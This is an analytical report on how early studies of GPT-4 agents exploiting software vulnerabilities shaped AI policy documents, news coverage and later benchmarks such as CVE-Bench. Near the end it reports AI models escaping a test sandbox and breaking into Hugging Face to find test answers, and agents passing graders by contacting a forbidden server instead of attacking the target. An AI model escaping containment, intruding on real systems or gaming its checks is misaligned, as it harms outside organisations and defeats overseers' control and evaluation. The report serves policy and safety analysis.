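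Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The UIUC papers did not contain one, because a trajectory requires the same test on successive models, and in 2024 the group had tested only one leading model. Kang had told Axios that he wanted to show trends, but the group did not publish results for a newer model on the June flaws until 2026.

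The papers were useful as an early warning because they showed that a model could carry out some attacks from beginning to end. A legislator could doubt that the 87% success rate would hold for other software and still conclude that somebody should run such tests on the next model. Even the 7% rate gave later researchers a baseline for measuring progress at finding flaws as well as exploiting them.

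Legislators also had good reasons to wait for better evidence. The sample was small and selective, no defenders were watching, and Rohlf's question had not been answered. None of the tests involved a power station, a water supply or a hospital. A legislator who had read only that GPT-4 could hack 87% of vulnerabilities "all by itself" would have badly overestimated what there was to regulate.

The amount of evidence needed to justify a law depends on what the law demands. The papers were an adequate reason to require testing, which is fairly cheap for a company that spends $100 million on training and would produce the missing evidence. They were far too weak to justify forbidding a model's release, or SB 1047's original penalties of up to 30% of the model's development cost. The bill contained both kinds of measure, so people who agreed about the UIUC results could still disagree about the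 bill. Later models became much better at hacking, which supports the warning but does not strengthen the 2024 evidence.

### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a working group on frontier models. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on 17 June 2025 and cites none of the three hacking papers. A citation was more likely there than in any bill analysis, because the report has 145 references and is about making policy from evidence. Kang's name appears in the reference list only as one of many co-authors on a paper about legal protection for researchers who test AI systems.

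Bommasani and colleagues took their overview of risks from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts. They placed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence", along with biological attacks and loss of control. Any influence the UIUC papers had on this classification would have come indirectly, through the international report's sources.

Bommasani and colleagues took their recent evidence on hacking from documents that AI companies publish about their own models. OpenAI had rated its "deep research" system a medium risk for cybersecurity in February 2025. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an "early warning" threshold, which meant a later version might soon reach the company's critical level. Google defines that level as significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more.

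The UIUC researchers estimated that their April agent was 2.8 times cheaper than a human expert and their February agent about eight times cheaper, both short of the factor of ten in Google's definition. These estimates are also for single flaws on test systems, whereas Google's definition covers the whole cost of a serious attack, including steps that the researchers skipped or did themselves.

The working group's preference for company documents is understandable, since those documents described the newest models and GPT-4 was by then two years old. But companies have an interest in how their products appear, and the UIUC papers, whatever their faults, came from outsiders. Bommasani and colleagues recognised the general problem and, under the motto "trust but verify", recommended independent evaluation with legal protection for the evaluators.

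Bommasani and colleagues also gave policymakers a test that applies to the April paper. They said officials should ask about "marginal risk", meaning whether a model creates dangers beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. On this test, the most important fact about the April agent would be whether it had looked up the exploits, which the published paper does not establish. But they rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They also accepted simulations and adversarial testing, noting that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. By that standard, the use of isolated copies was no reason to ignore the UIUC results.

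### SB 53 and laws elsewhere

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed many of the working group's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) begins with the complaint that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation. The staff answered with a passage from the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless, while those that wait may be unprepared for a sudden leap in abilities. The passage is about AI risks in general, though the same dilemma applies to a study of 15 flaws.

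The July 2025 version of the bill included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" in its definition of a "dangerous capability", which was so broad that GPT-4 might have met it in 2024. But the bill's duties concerned catastrophic risks, in which such a capability contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people or to more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The financial threshold was twice that of SB 1047, and many small attacks could reach it together only if they were part of one scheme or course of conduct.

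SB 53 mainly required large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks. They also had to state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. A company whose assessments nobody outside could reproduce would still comply if it said so publicly.

The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, and it became law in September 2025. Some supporters talked about agents. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Darius Emrani, who runs a company that serves builders of AI agents, called self-driving cars "the first AI agents" and argued that transparency had made them safer. By then there was also evidence of harm outside the laboratory in a new Anthropic report on how criminals were using AI, which the Center for AI Safety listed in *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, on the bill's passage. The law's high threshold mattered in 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging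 Face and the state said, according to Mission Local, that SB 53 did not require the incident to be reported.

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores proposed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Bommasani and colleagues described it as one of several state bills that would make companies publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo yearly audits. Such laws set out duties and seldom cite research, so their wording cannot show whether the drafters knew of the UIUC papers.

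The European Union's rules were closer to what the group had tested. Its AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 training operations, which Sharp and Tosney mentioned for comparison and which is roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Findings about GPT-4 therefore applied to the kind of model the EU regulates, while in California they were only an indication of what future models might do. The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, includes cyber offence among the risks they must assess.

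### Witnesses in Congress

A US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on 25 March 2025 about how the military could use AI. In the transcript, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025), neither the senators nor the three witnesses mention the UIUC papers in their opening statements.

Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND spoke about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide variety of mental tasks. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. He said such a system might find and exploit flaws so well that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike" against which the enemy could not retaliate. Like Wiener, Mitre was arguing from what future systems might do. A GPT-4 agent would have been a poor example for his argument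 because it needed descriptions of the flaws.

David Ferris of the AI company Cohere said reports had shown that hostile countries were using AI to automate intrusion attempts and write more convincing phishing messages. He did not name the reports. The UIUC results would have been relevant to the claim about intrusion attempts, but only as evidence that such automation was possible, because they included nothing about what any country was doing.

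By the end of 2025, AI companies were warning Congress themselves. Two House subcommittees heard from Anthropic and Google on 17 December. Royal Hansen, Google's vice-president for privacy, safety and security engineering, testified for the company (*Testimony of Royal Hansen*, 2025). In his statement, Anthropic's Logan Graham wrote of "the first indicator of a future" in which AI models could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, despite strong safeguards. As background to the hearing, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) reported on a new Stanford study of a hacking agent called Artemis and on OpenAI's warning that its coming models would probably pose a high cybersecurity risk.

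## Government and international risk assessments, 2024 to 2026

The California working group took its overview of AI risks from the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments. The report's interim edition, from May 2024, cites one of the three UIUC papers, the February website study. The first full edition, from January 2025, cites another, the June study of zero-days. The section on cyberattacks in the 2026 edition cites none of the three. GPT-4's 87% success rate appears in none of these sections, but it does appear in a public database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The AI-generated explanation beside it gets the type of flaw wrong.

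### The website study in the interim report

Governments commissioned the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* at an AI summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the letter supporting SB 1047, led the work. In the first edition, an interim report published in 2024, the experts wrote that AI systems could already manage basic security challenges and "narrow cyber tasks such as hacking a highly insecure website". They cited four papers for this, including the February UIUC study. The other three covered PentestGPT, a system for penetration testing; AutoAttacker, a system for automating attacks; and language models that tried to gain extra privileges on Linux computers. The general point would have stood without the UIUC study, though the website example probably comes from it.

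The experts' phrase "highly insecure" fairly describes the practice websites, which researchers had built with flaws in them. The experts did not give the success rate, the number of flaws or the number of attempts, and they did not mention the sandbox. These omissions matter little because the experts claimed only that such an attack is possible, and one success is enough to show that. Quoting the 73.3% success rate would have required all the other details. Their wording also fits the study's test on live websites, in which GPT-4 found one flaw across about 50 sites.

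The experts cited the February paper again as evidence of what models could not do. They wrote that existing models appeared unable to carry out "multi-step cybersecurity tasks that require longer horizon planning". The paper only partly supports this. GPT-4 rarely exploited the hard flaws, but its two successes with them took several steps, and Fang and colleagues had emphasised how complex the successful attacks were. The experts evidently gave more weight to the failures, which is reasonable because more than half of all attempts in the study failed.

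They were less careful with a diagram adapted from the same paper. In its caption, "a novice hacker" gives the model some security textbooks and points it at a website, and the model finds an attack that works "through trial and error". The textbooks correspond to the six documents that the researchers supplied, and "trial and error" suggests repeated attempts. However, no novices took part in the study, and the researchers wrote the detailed prompt on which the agent's success depended. The caption also describes a successful attack, whereas GPT-4 never managed to exploit four of the 15 flaws. The diagram thus presents a study of attacks without a human operator as an example of "human uplift".

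The section does not cite the April study, which had appeared about a month earlier. The experts pointed out, without giving a source, that patching takes time and labour, so attackers can still break into systems that nobody has fixed yet. This is the problem of one-day vulnerabilities, and the April study would have been a fitting citation because it directly tested whether an agent could exploit them.

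Overall, they thought AI could make attacks cheaper and reduce the skill required, but they saw "no substantial evidence yet" that it could automate sophisticated tasks well enough to favour attackers over defenders.

### The June study in the 2025 edition

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, gave as an example of progress since the interim edition that teams of LLM agents can work together to find "previously unknown ('zero-day') vulnerabilities, albeit not highly complicated ones". Its only source for this is the third UIUC paper.

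The flaws in that paper were already public, and the researchers had only withheld the descriptions from the agents. New Atlas had made the same mistake of calling the flaws previously unknown. It is an easy mistake to make by dropping "to the agent" from the abstract's phrase "unknown to the agent ahead of time".

The report's list of definitions adds to the confusion by defining a zero-day as "an undiscovered or unpatched security flaw in software or hardware". This is close to ordinary usage if "unpatched" means that no patch exists. But if it means that a particular system lacks the patch, one-days also count as zero-days, including the June flaws, even though those were already known.

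The experts included only one caveat, that the flaws were not very complicated. They left out the number of flaws, the five attempts, the isolated copies, and the user accounts and documents that the agents received. They also left out the success rate, so the researchers' later correction from 53% to 42% made New Atlas's headline out of date but not the experts' sentence.

The June result improved on earlier work because of how the researchers organised the agents, since the team and the single agent both ran on GPT-4. If a new arrangement of agents can more than double what an existing model achieves, a risk assessment based on tests at the model's release may understate what people will later do with it.

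The same section contains better evidence that AI can find unknown flaws. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches source code, had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The discovery led to a fix instead of an attack. A reader of the section would conclude that both Google and the Illinois group had shown that AI can find unknown flaws, but only Google clearly had.

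The experts based their view of the trend on tests that researchers had repeated on successive models. OpenAI's GPT-4o detected 21% of the flaws in software from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and its successor o1, released four months later, detected 79%. The best result on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, rose from 10% to 17.5% between two Anthropic models released in March and June 2024. Governor Newsom had asked for this sort of evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

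Cybench also compares the models with people. Without guidance, models solved no exercise that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. The UIUC papers contain no such comparison. The experts listed the shortage of human baselines among the main gaps in the evidence.

They also wrote that no published system had yet broken into real networks by itself. They did not discuss the February paper's claim of "concrete harm", which the test on live websites had not supported.

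Some of the experts' warnings about hacking tests resemble the objections to the UIUC papers. They noted that a model may already have seen the code in a test, or read tutorials and solutions on blogs, which would inflate its score. Chris Rohlf had made a similar complaint about the April agent, though he suspected it found the solutions during the test. The experts also noted that scores can be too low, because success rates usually ignore near misses in which a person with moderate skill could finish the attack. The UIUC percentages ignore them as well.

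On balance the experts described the danger as "growing but currently limited risks".

### The evidence that replaced the papers

An update to the report in October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), drew on a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency considered it almost certain (a probability of at least 95%) that AI would make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027. This is an intelligence judgement that no single experiment could confirm or refute. The two earlier editions had cited an older NCSC assessment, published in January 2024, before the first UIUC paper.

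The update also reported that, in the final of DARPA's competition, one AI system found 77% of the "synthetic" flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. Synthetic flaws are ones the organisers added on purpose, as Fang and colleagues had done with their practice websites.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, gives the 77% figure twice. The section on cyberattacks explains that the organisers had introduced the flaws. The summary, which busy officials are most likely to read, refers to 77% of "vulnerabilities in real software". The software was real, but the summary omits that the flaws were planted. It also says the result put the system in the "top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". This is hard to reconcile with the section on cyberattacks, which says the competitors in DARPA's final used AI systems. The ranking may come from a different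 contest. The omission resembles those in the coverage of the UIUC papers, where short versions kept the percentage but dropped a condition stated in the full text.

The experts cite none of the three UIUC papers in the section. They cite two other papers to show that AI systems can probe networks for weaknesses under laboratory conditions. One was co-written by Shanchieh Yang, who had told an IBM reporter that as a reviewer he would reject the 87% claim. The experts also report that AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Among their sources for this are Happe and Cito, whose work on penetration testing predates the UIUC papers. In 2024 the experts had cited the February UIUC paper to support much the same point.

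The experts did not explain why they stopped citing the group's work, but they need not have lost confidence in it. GPT-4 was almost three years old by then, and newer tests measured similar abilities in newer models. The experts describe CyberGym, one of four tests they use to show progress over time, as measuring whether a model can trigger "known" vulnerabilities in real software, which is close to the task in the April study.

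The experts also had evidence from outside the laboratory, which the UIUC papers could not supply. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for important decisions. To support the general statement that attackers were using AI, the experts cited two documents from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google. Bommasani and colleagues had relied on company documents in the same way. Only the companies can see what customers do with their models, so there is no obvious substitute for these documents, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

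Government agencies provided a smaller part of the evidence. The experts cited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for the view that AI had mostly sped up or enlarged existing kinds of attack, and NIST's vulnerability database for a flaw that Big Sleep had found. They used publications by the UK's AI Security Institute mainly for questions of method, such as how to find out what a model can really do. They mentioned that outsiders, using better tools and instructions, had got more hacking ability out of some models than tests before release had shown. Kang's group had argued this in 2024, but the experts cited other researchers.

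The judgements in the three main editions changed as follows.

| Edition | What AI systems could do by themselves | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Basic challenges and narrow tasks, but not multi-step tasks that need longer planning | No substantial evidence of an advantage for attackers |
| January 2025 | Tasks of low and medium complexity, but no real intrusions by published systems | Risks growing but limited |
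| February 2026 | More parts of an attack, but no reported attack from beginning to end | Strong evidence of use by criminals and states, uncertain effect on the scale and severity of attacks |

The experts became more certain that attackers use AI, but they did not say in any of the three editions that it could carry out a serious attack alone. The first and second rows each include one example from the UIUC papers.

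That position did not last through 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement from August 2026 on the most urgent research, begins its cybersecurity update by stating that autonomous capabilities and incidents have increased. It cites the attack that Anthropic reported in 2025 and the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the statement, many scientists expected similar abilities to spread to other models and disrupt cybersecurity within months.

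### Germany's cyber agency in 2024 and 2026

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the assessment *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* on 23 April 2024. On the same day, the magazine Security Today described GPT-4 as "capable of autonomously exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities".

The BSI had reached the opposite conclusion. The German technology site heise reported in *BSI* that the agency had found language models could write simple malware, but not advanced and previously unknown kinds. The agency did not think AI could yet find and exploit zero-days independently, and it knew of no tool that automated a whole attack, from choosing a target to getting inside. "Agents that can independently compromise any infrastructure are not yet available", the agency wrote, and it thought them unlikely in the near future.

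All of this is compatible with the UIUC results. People had chosen the targets in the April study, the flaws were public, and the agent exploited only one of the 15 without a description. But the BSI's standard was also very high, since an agent that can compromise *any* infrastructure would be far more capable than one that can break into the many systems whose owners have not installed last month's patches. The April study tested the second kind of agent, and its results suggest that a limited version already existed. Taken alone, the BSI's sentence would have led readers to underestimate GPT-4, and Security Today's headline would have led them to overestimate it.

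Two years later, in April 2026, Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, struck a different tone. It expected Claude Mythos to have significant consequences for the cyber threat and was in contact with Anthropic about it, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026), an article on a German government-backed website. By August, the BSI and Germany's domestic intelligence service were warning that attackers increasingly used advanced models to automate attacks and carry them out on a larger scale. The OECD's database entry on that warning, *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), also refers to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents exploited vulnerabilities.

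### How the OECD's entry came about

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database, covers the April study in an entry titled *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* and dated 17 April 2024. The entry has two short paragraphs, both marked as AI-generated.

The first paragraph summarizes the study, stating that GPT-4 can exploit real vulnerabilities "by reading public advisories, achieving an 87% success rate", and that this ability is "unmatched by other AI models or traditional tools". The second paragraph, which explains why the monitor includes the story, describes the study as a demonstration of "autonomous exploitation of zero-day vulnerabilities". The two paragraphs contradict each other because a zero-day, in the usual sense, has no public advisory.

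The entry includes only the first of the five conditions, that the agent had descriptions of the flaws. It omits the 7% success rate without them, the 15 flaws, the five attempts and the isolated copies, although its second paragraph mentions that no actual harm or attack had occurred. "Unmatched by other AI models" is also too broad, since the researchers had not tested GPT-4's main commercial rivals.

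The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor's entries are produced. A news service called Event Registry collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, uses a summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then repeat both steps on the text of each article, and if the articles' labels disagree with the event's, the event takes the most common label among them. Finally, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles and checks whether the monitor already has an entry on the same event.

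This procedure never uses the study that a news story is about. None of the 13 news reports on the April study explained the five attempts or mentioned that its tests used isolated copies, so a model working from articles like those could not have included either. Selecting the three articles by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries doesn't help, because a well-known outlet can be as wrong about a technical term as an obscure one.

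The vote among articles guards against some mistakes in the label. If two of three articles describe a hazard and one an incident, the event is labelled a hazard. No similar vote decides whether the flaws were zero-days, so one article with the wrong term may be enough to put it into the text. Kyle's report on ZeroSecurity, which used the phrase "Zero-Day Flaws", appeared on 17 April, the date of the entry. Maruccia made the same mistake at TechSpot. The model may also have added the term itself, since "autonomously exploiting vulnerabilities" and "zero-day" often occur together in writing about security.

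The explanation was probably written much later than its date suggests. Before November 2024 the monitor sorted stories with older machine-learning methods, and the OECD has been reviewing the earlier entries with the new system. The explanation also applies definitions that the OECD first published on 6 May 2024, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. If a model wrote the explanation during this later review, the correct description of the flaws had already been available for months.

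Under those definitions, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The entry on GPT-4 is correctly classed as a hazard, because the researchers harmed nobody but criminals could use such an agent.

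But the hazard label gives very little information, because "plausibly" sets no minimum probability. The study would have qualified whether GPT-4 had exploited all 15 flaws or only one. In April 2026, the monitor used the same language about plausible harm in OECD's *AI Models Accelerate Vulnerability Discovery, Raising Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), an entry about Anthropic's newest models and warnings from the White House and Singapore of threats to critical infrastructure and financial systems. A count of hazards over the years would give that entry and the test of 15 flaws equal weight.

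The OECD tells readers, in a notice above every entry, not to present the information as the official position of the OECD or its members, so it would be wrong to write that the OECD had found GPT-4 able to exploit zero-days. It also warns that it does not independently verify information from others and that there may be errors.

These warnings do not quite cover the mistake, however. The OECD says that any views in the monitor belong solely to the news outlets that created them, but a language model wrote the explanation in the GPT-4 entry on the OECD's behalf, so the notice leaves nobody responsible for it. Officials who use the monitor for its stated purpose, to "provide the evidence-base to inform related AI policy discussions", will also see the OECD's name on the page. Checking everything by hand would be a lot of work, since the OECD puts the number of new incidents and hazards at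 about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Still, an automatic check for contradictions between an entry's summary and its explanation might have caught this mistake.

### What the missing conditions would change

The table covers the three texts that use a UIUC study. The first two columns do not apply to the international reports, because the agents in the February and June studies were not given descriptions of the vulnerabilities.

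| Text | Study | Agent had a description | 7% without it | About 15 flaws | Best of five attempts | Isolated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | February | Does not apply | Does not apply | No | Only "trial and error" | No |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | June | Does not apply | Does not apply | No | No | No |
| OECD monitor | April | Yes | No | No | No | No |

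By this count the OECD's monitor does no worse than the international reports, but the count is a limited measure of care. The interim report omits nearly every detail and is still the most careful of the three, because its claim is so modest that the omitted details would not weaken it. The OECD's entry is the least careful, because it gives a precise percentage without most of the information needed to interpret it and misidentifies the flaws the agents found. The sentence in the 2025 report falls between them, since it gives no misleading number but makes the same mistake about the flaws.

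The interim report's conclusion would stand, and might even look firmer, if the report included all the test conditions. The experts had doubted that AI could automate sophisticated attacks, and a single-attempt success rate of 42.7% on insecure practice websites gives no reason to drop that doubt. Using the April study would have required a small change, since GPT-4 had by then exploited flaws in real software as well. But its success rate fell to 7% without descriptions of the flaws, which would have supported the experts' caution.

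An accurate version of the sentence in the 2025 report would be hardly any longer: teams of LLM agents can find and exploit some recently published flaws in web software without being given a description of them. It would no longer be an example of AI finding unknown flaws. The experts' conclusion about growing but limited risks would still hold, because they also had Big Sleep's discovery, DARPA's competition and the rising scores on repeated tests. Similarly, officials should know that the organisers planted the flaws behind the 77% figure in the 2026 summary, but the experts' judgement about cyberattacks depends much more on what criminals and governments were already doing with AI.

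The OECD's entry would remain a hazard with every condition restored, though its stated reason would have to change.

None of these assessments' conclusions about the level of risk depended on the missing conditions. This was partly because the conclusions were broad, and partly because the international reports used each UIUC paper as one example among many, whereas news stories about a single study had no other evidence.

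The mistake matters more for advice on what to do about the risk, because faster patching helps only against flaws that are already public. An official who relied on the OECD entry's explanation in 2024 would have prepared for attacks that no patch could prevent, although the study behind the entry had mainly demonstrated attacks on published flaws.

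## After stronger models arrived: how the 2024 findings are used in 2025 and 2026

Kang's own group made the first major correction to the 2024 figures in March 2025, when it published CVE-Bench, a set of 40 flaws in real web software that anyone can use to test an agent. GPT-4o, a newer model than the GPT-4 of the 2024 papers, exploited about an eighth of the flaws when given a description and a tenth without one. Eleven months later OpenAI reported that a new model had exploited 90% of the flaws without a description. By the summer of 2026 AI models had broken into real companies. California legislators held a hearing on the subject that August, and no one mentioned the UIUC papers.

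### Forty flaws and much lower scores

The researchers had picked the flaws for their 2024 papers one by one. For CVE-Bench, Kang and his colleagues started with every flaw published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept those rated critical in free, open-source web applications. Kang said in an April 2025 talk that they then dropped about half, because the old version of the software had disappeared or reproducing the flaw took resources the public could not get. Each of the remaining 40 took five to 24 hours of work to set up and exploit. This sample is fairer than the earlier ones, but it still leaves out flaws the researchers could not reproduce, which was Rohlf's main complaint about the April 2024 study. A critical rating also does not mean that a flaw is hard to exploit, since ease of exploitation raises the score.

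An agent in CVE-Bench has eight possible goals, such as reading secret files, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. A program checks whether the agent has reached any of them, which people did by hand in April 2024. The agent gets the public description of the flaw in the "one-day" condition but not in the "zero-day" condition, although all 40 flaws were public.

The group tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o, including the June paper's team of planner, manager and specialists. The published results conflict. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 13%. The introduction gives this as the rate with descriptions, but the results section gives 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions, lists 12.5% (five flaws) with descriptions and 10% (four flaws) without, counting the best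 of five attempts. Its figures fit Kang's talk better than those in the results section, since he put the rate without descriptions at about 10%.

The 95% Wilson interval for five flaws out of 40 is about 5% to 26%. For GPT-4's 13 out of 15 in April 2024, it was 62% to 96%. These ranges are too far apart for chance to explain the difference, and the newer model had the lower score. Most of the gap probably comes from the flaws themselves and how the researchers chose them.

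Kang drew much the same conclusion about the June study. He told his audience that his earlier team of agents could find and exploit "up to 60%" of "15 random vulnerabilities", against about 10% in CVE-Bench. His account does not match the papers. The researchers had kept only web flaws that they could reproduce, so the sample was not random, and the figure was 53% in the first version and 42% in the revision. The CVE-Bench paper, published a month before the talk, counts 25 flaws in the April and June studies together. That total fits 15 flaws in the April study and 14 in the June study, with four in both, so the group was already using the revised June set. A summary of Kang's second talk on the benchmark calls the 60% claim "unreliable", which is fair, though 60% was never a published result.

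CVE-Bench also weakens the other famous finding from 2024, that an agent's success rate fell from 87% to 7% without descriptions of the flaws. On the new flaws, the rate fell only from 12.5% to 10%, and one agent, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions. Much of this is due to the scoring, which counts an agent as successful if it reaches any of eight goals, even through an unintended flaw. In one case, AutoGPT was given the description of a flaw in a payroll program but got in through an easier one in the login form. The value of a description therefore depends on the test, and the 7% is not a general measure of how well GPT-4 could find flaws.

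*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two faults in the first version of the benchmark that let agents get credit for attacks that had not worked. In some tasks the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server, and agents passed by contacting the server themselves. In others the grading program accepted a certain command in the database's log as proof of success, even if the database had not carried it out. Fixing these faults cut success rates by "up to 10%" and "up to 32.5%" respectively. Neither figure can be a fall in percentage points across the whole benchmark, because the first fix affected three of the 40 tasks (7.5%) and the second affected nine (22.5%). Subtracting either figure from a published overall score would therefore give a wrong result.

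### The second 87%

OpenAI uses CVE-Bench as one of three tests for judging how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 90%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87%, according to OpenAI's safety report on the newer model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

The predecessor's score is the same number as in the April 2024 headlines, under nearly opposite conditions.

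| Test | Model | Description of the flaw | What the rate counts | Flaws | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIUC, April 2024 | GPT-4 | Yes | Best of five attempts | 15 | 87% |
| UIUC, April 2024 | GPT-4 | No | Best of five attempts | 15 | 7% |
| CVE-Bench, March 2025 | GPT-4o | Yes | Best of five attempts | 40 | 12.5% |
| CVE-Bench, March 2025 | GPT-4o | No | Best of five attempts | 40 | 10% |
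| CVE-Bench, February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Single attempts | 34 | 87% |
| CVE-Bench, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | No | Single attempts | 34 | 90% |

OpenAI did not consider the second 87% enough for a "High" rating, which it gives to models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It had withheld the rating from GPT-5.2-Codex because the model was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests and received the rating as a precaution, though OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model deserved it. In 2024, Dark Reading wrote that agents could exploit "most public vulnerabilities" based only on the first 87%, a result from an agent that was given descriptions of the vulnerabilities and five attempts.

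The new figure has conditions that a news story could easily omit. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems, and it used version 1.0, whose grading faults an audit had exposed in July 2025. OpenAI's experts considered the security flaws in the tasks relatively straightforward, and the company warned that web applications matter less to attackers than flaws deeper in a computer's system. The flaws had also been public for about 20 months, so the model might have read about them in training, a possibility Zhu and colleagues had tried to rule out in the June 2024 paper. OpenAI does not discuss that possibility for CVE-Bench, yet it calls its set-up the "zero-day prompt configuration". Zhu and colleagues evidently had a similar worry, because in version 2.0 they stopped writing fixed secrets into the tasks in case these ended up in training data.

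The two grading faults cannot explain GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% score. Even if all 12 affected tasks were among the 34 and every success on them was false, the model would still have exploited more than half. *CyberEvolver* describes another fault in the tasks that use WordPress. It also lists two other systems from early 2026 that reached only 30% in five attempts, so 90% should not be treated as typical of AI agents.

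Tests by the security company Irregular show the same trend. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's long, multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, solved seven of 11. Irregular also says the later model found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems.

### When the sandbox failed

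On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days, flaws unknown even to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy at Anthropic, later told California legislators that about 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. She said that "finding vulnerabilities is no longer the hard part" and that the difficulty was now fixing them fast enough. In April 2024 Fang and colleagues had concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

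OpenAI disclosed the second event on 21 July. It had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, with their usual safeguards reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated their test environment from the internet, and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. Legislative staff in California quoted Politico's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face judged that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but that no human could have worked as fast.

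Two of the old disputes over the UIUC papers look different after this. When reporters in 2024 left out that the tests ran on isolated copies, they made the results sound more dangerous than they were. By 2026, the strength of that isolation was itself a safety question. Rohlf had also asked whether GPT-4 worked out its attacks or looked up the answers. The OpenAI models broke into a company to look up the answers, so behavior that would have made a score meaningless in 2024 now demonstrated a dangerous ability. A small, harmless example had occurred in CVE-Bench a year earlier, when GPT-4o agents contacted the forbidden server directly instead of attacking the website.

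After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Guru said that Claude had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside contractor had left the internet connection open, the model had been told in its instructions that it had no connection, and the organisations' names closely resembled those of the invented targets.

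Tests by governments and companies have changed too. The UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview on 13 April, and Guru said that tests before the release had shown Anthropic that this model was different. OpenAI now tests its models on 15 multi-step attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of them and GPT-5.2-Codex in 53%. These tasks are harder than those in the UIUC papers, but the scoring is more generous, because OpenAI counts an attack as a success if any of 16 attempts works. OpenAI also warns that the networks do not yet represent a hardened target, where defences and monitoring might stop the model. News stories that report only the 80% will leave out this context, as coverage did in 2024.

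### What California's legislators read and heard

On 10 August 2026 two committees of the California State Assembly held a joint hearing on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The staff background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites none of the UIUC papers, and the only academic paper it does cite is about robots. Four of its 12 footnotes refer to announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI. Others refer to Politico, SB 53 and the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview.

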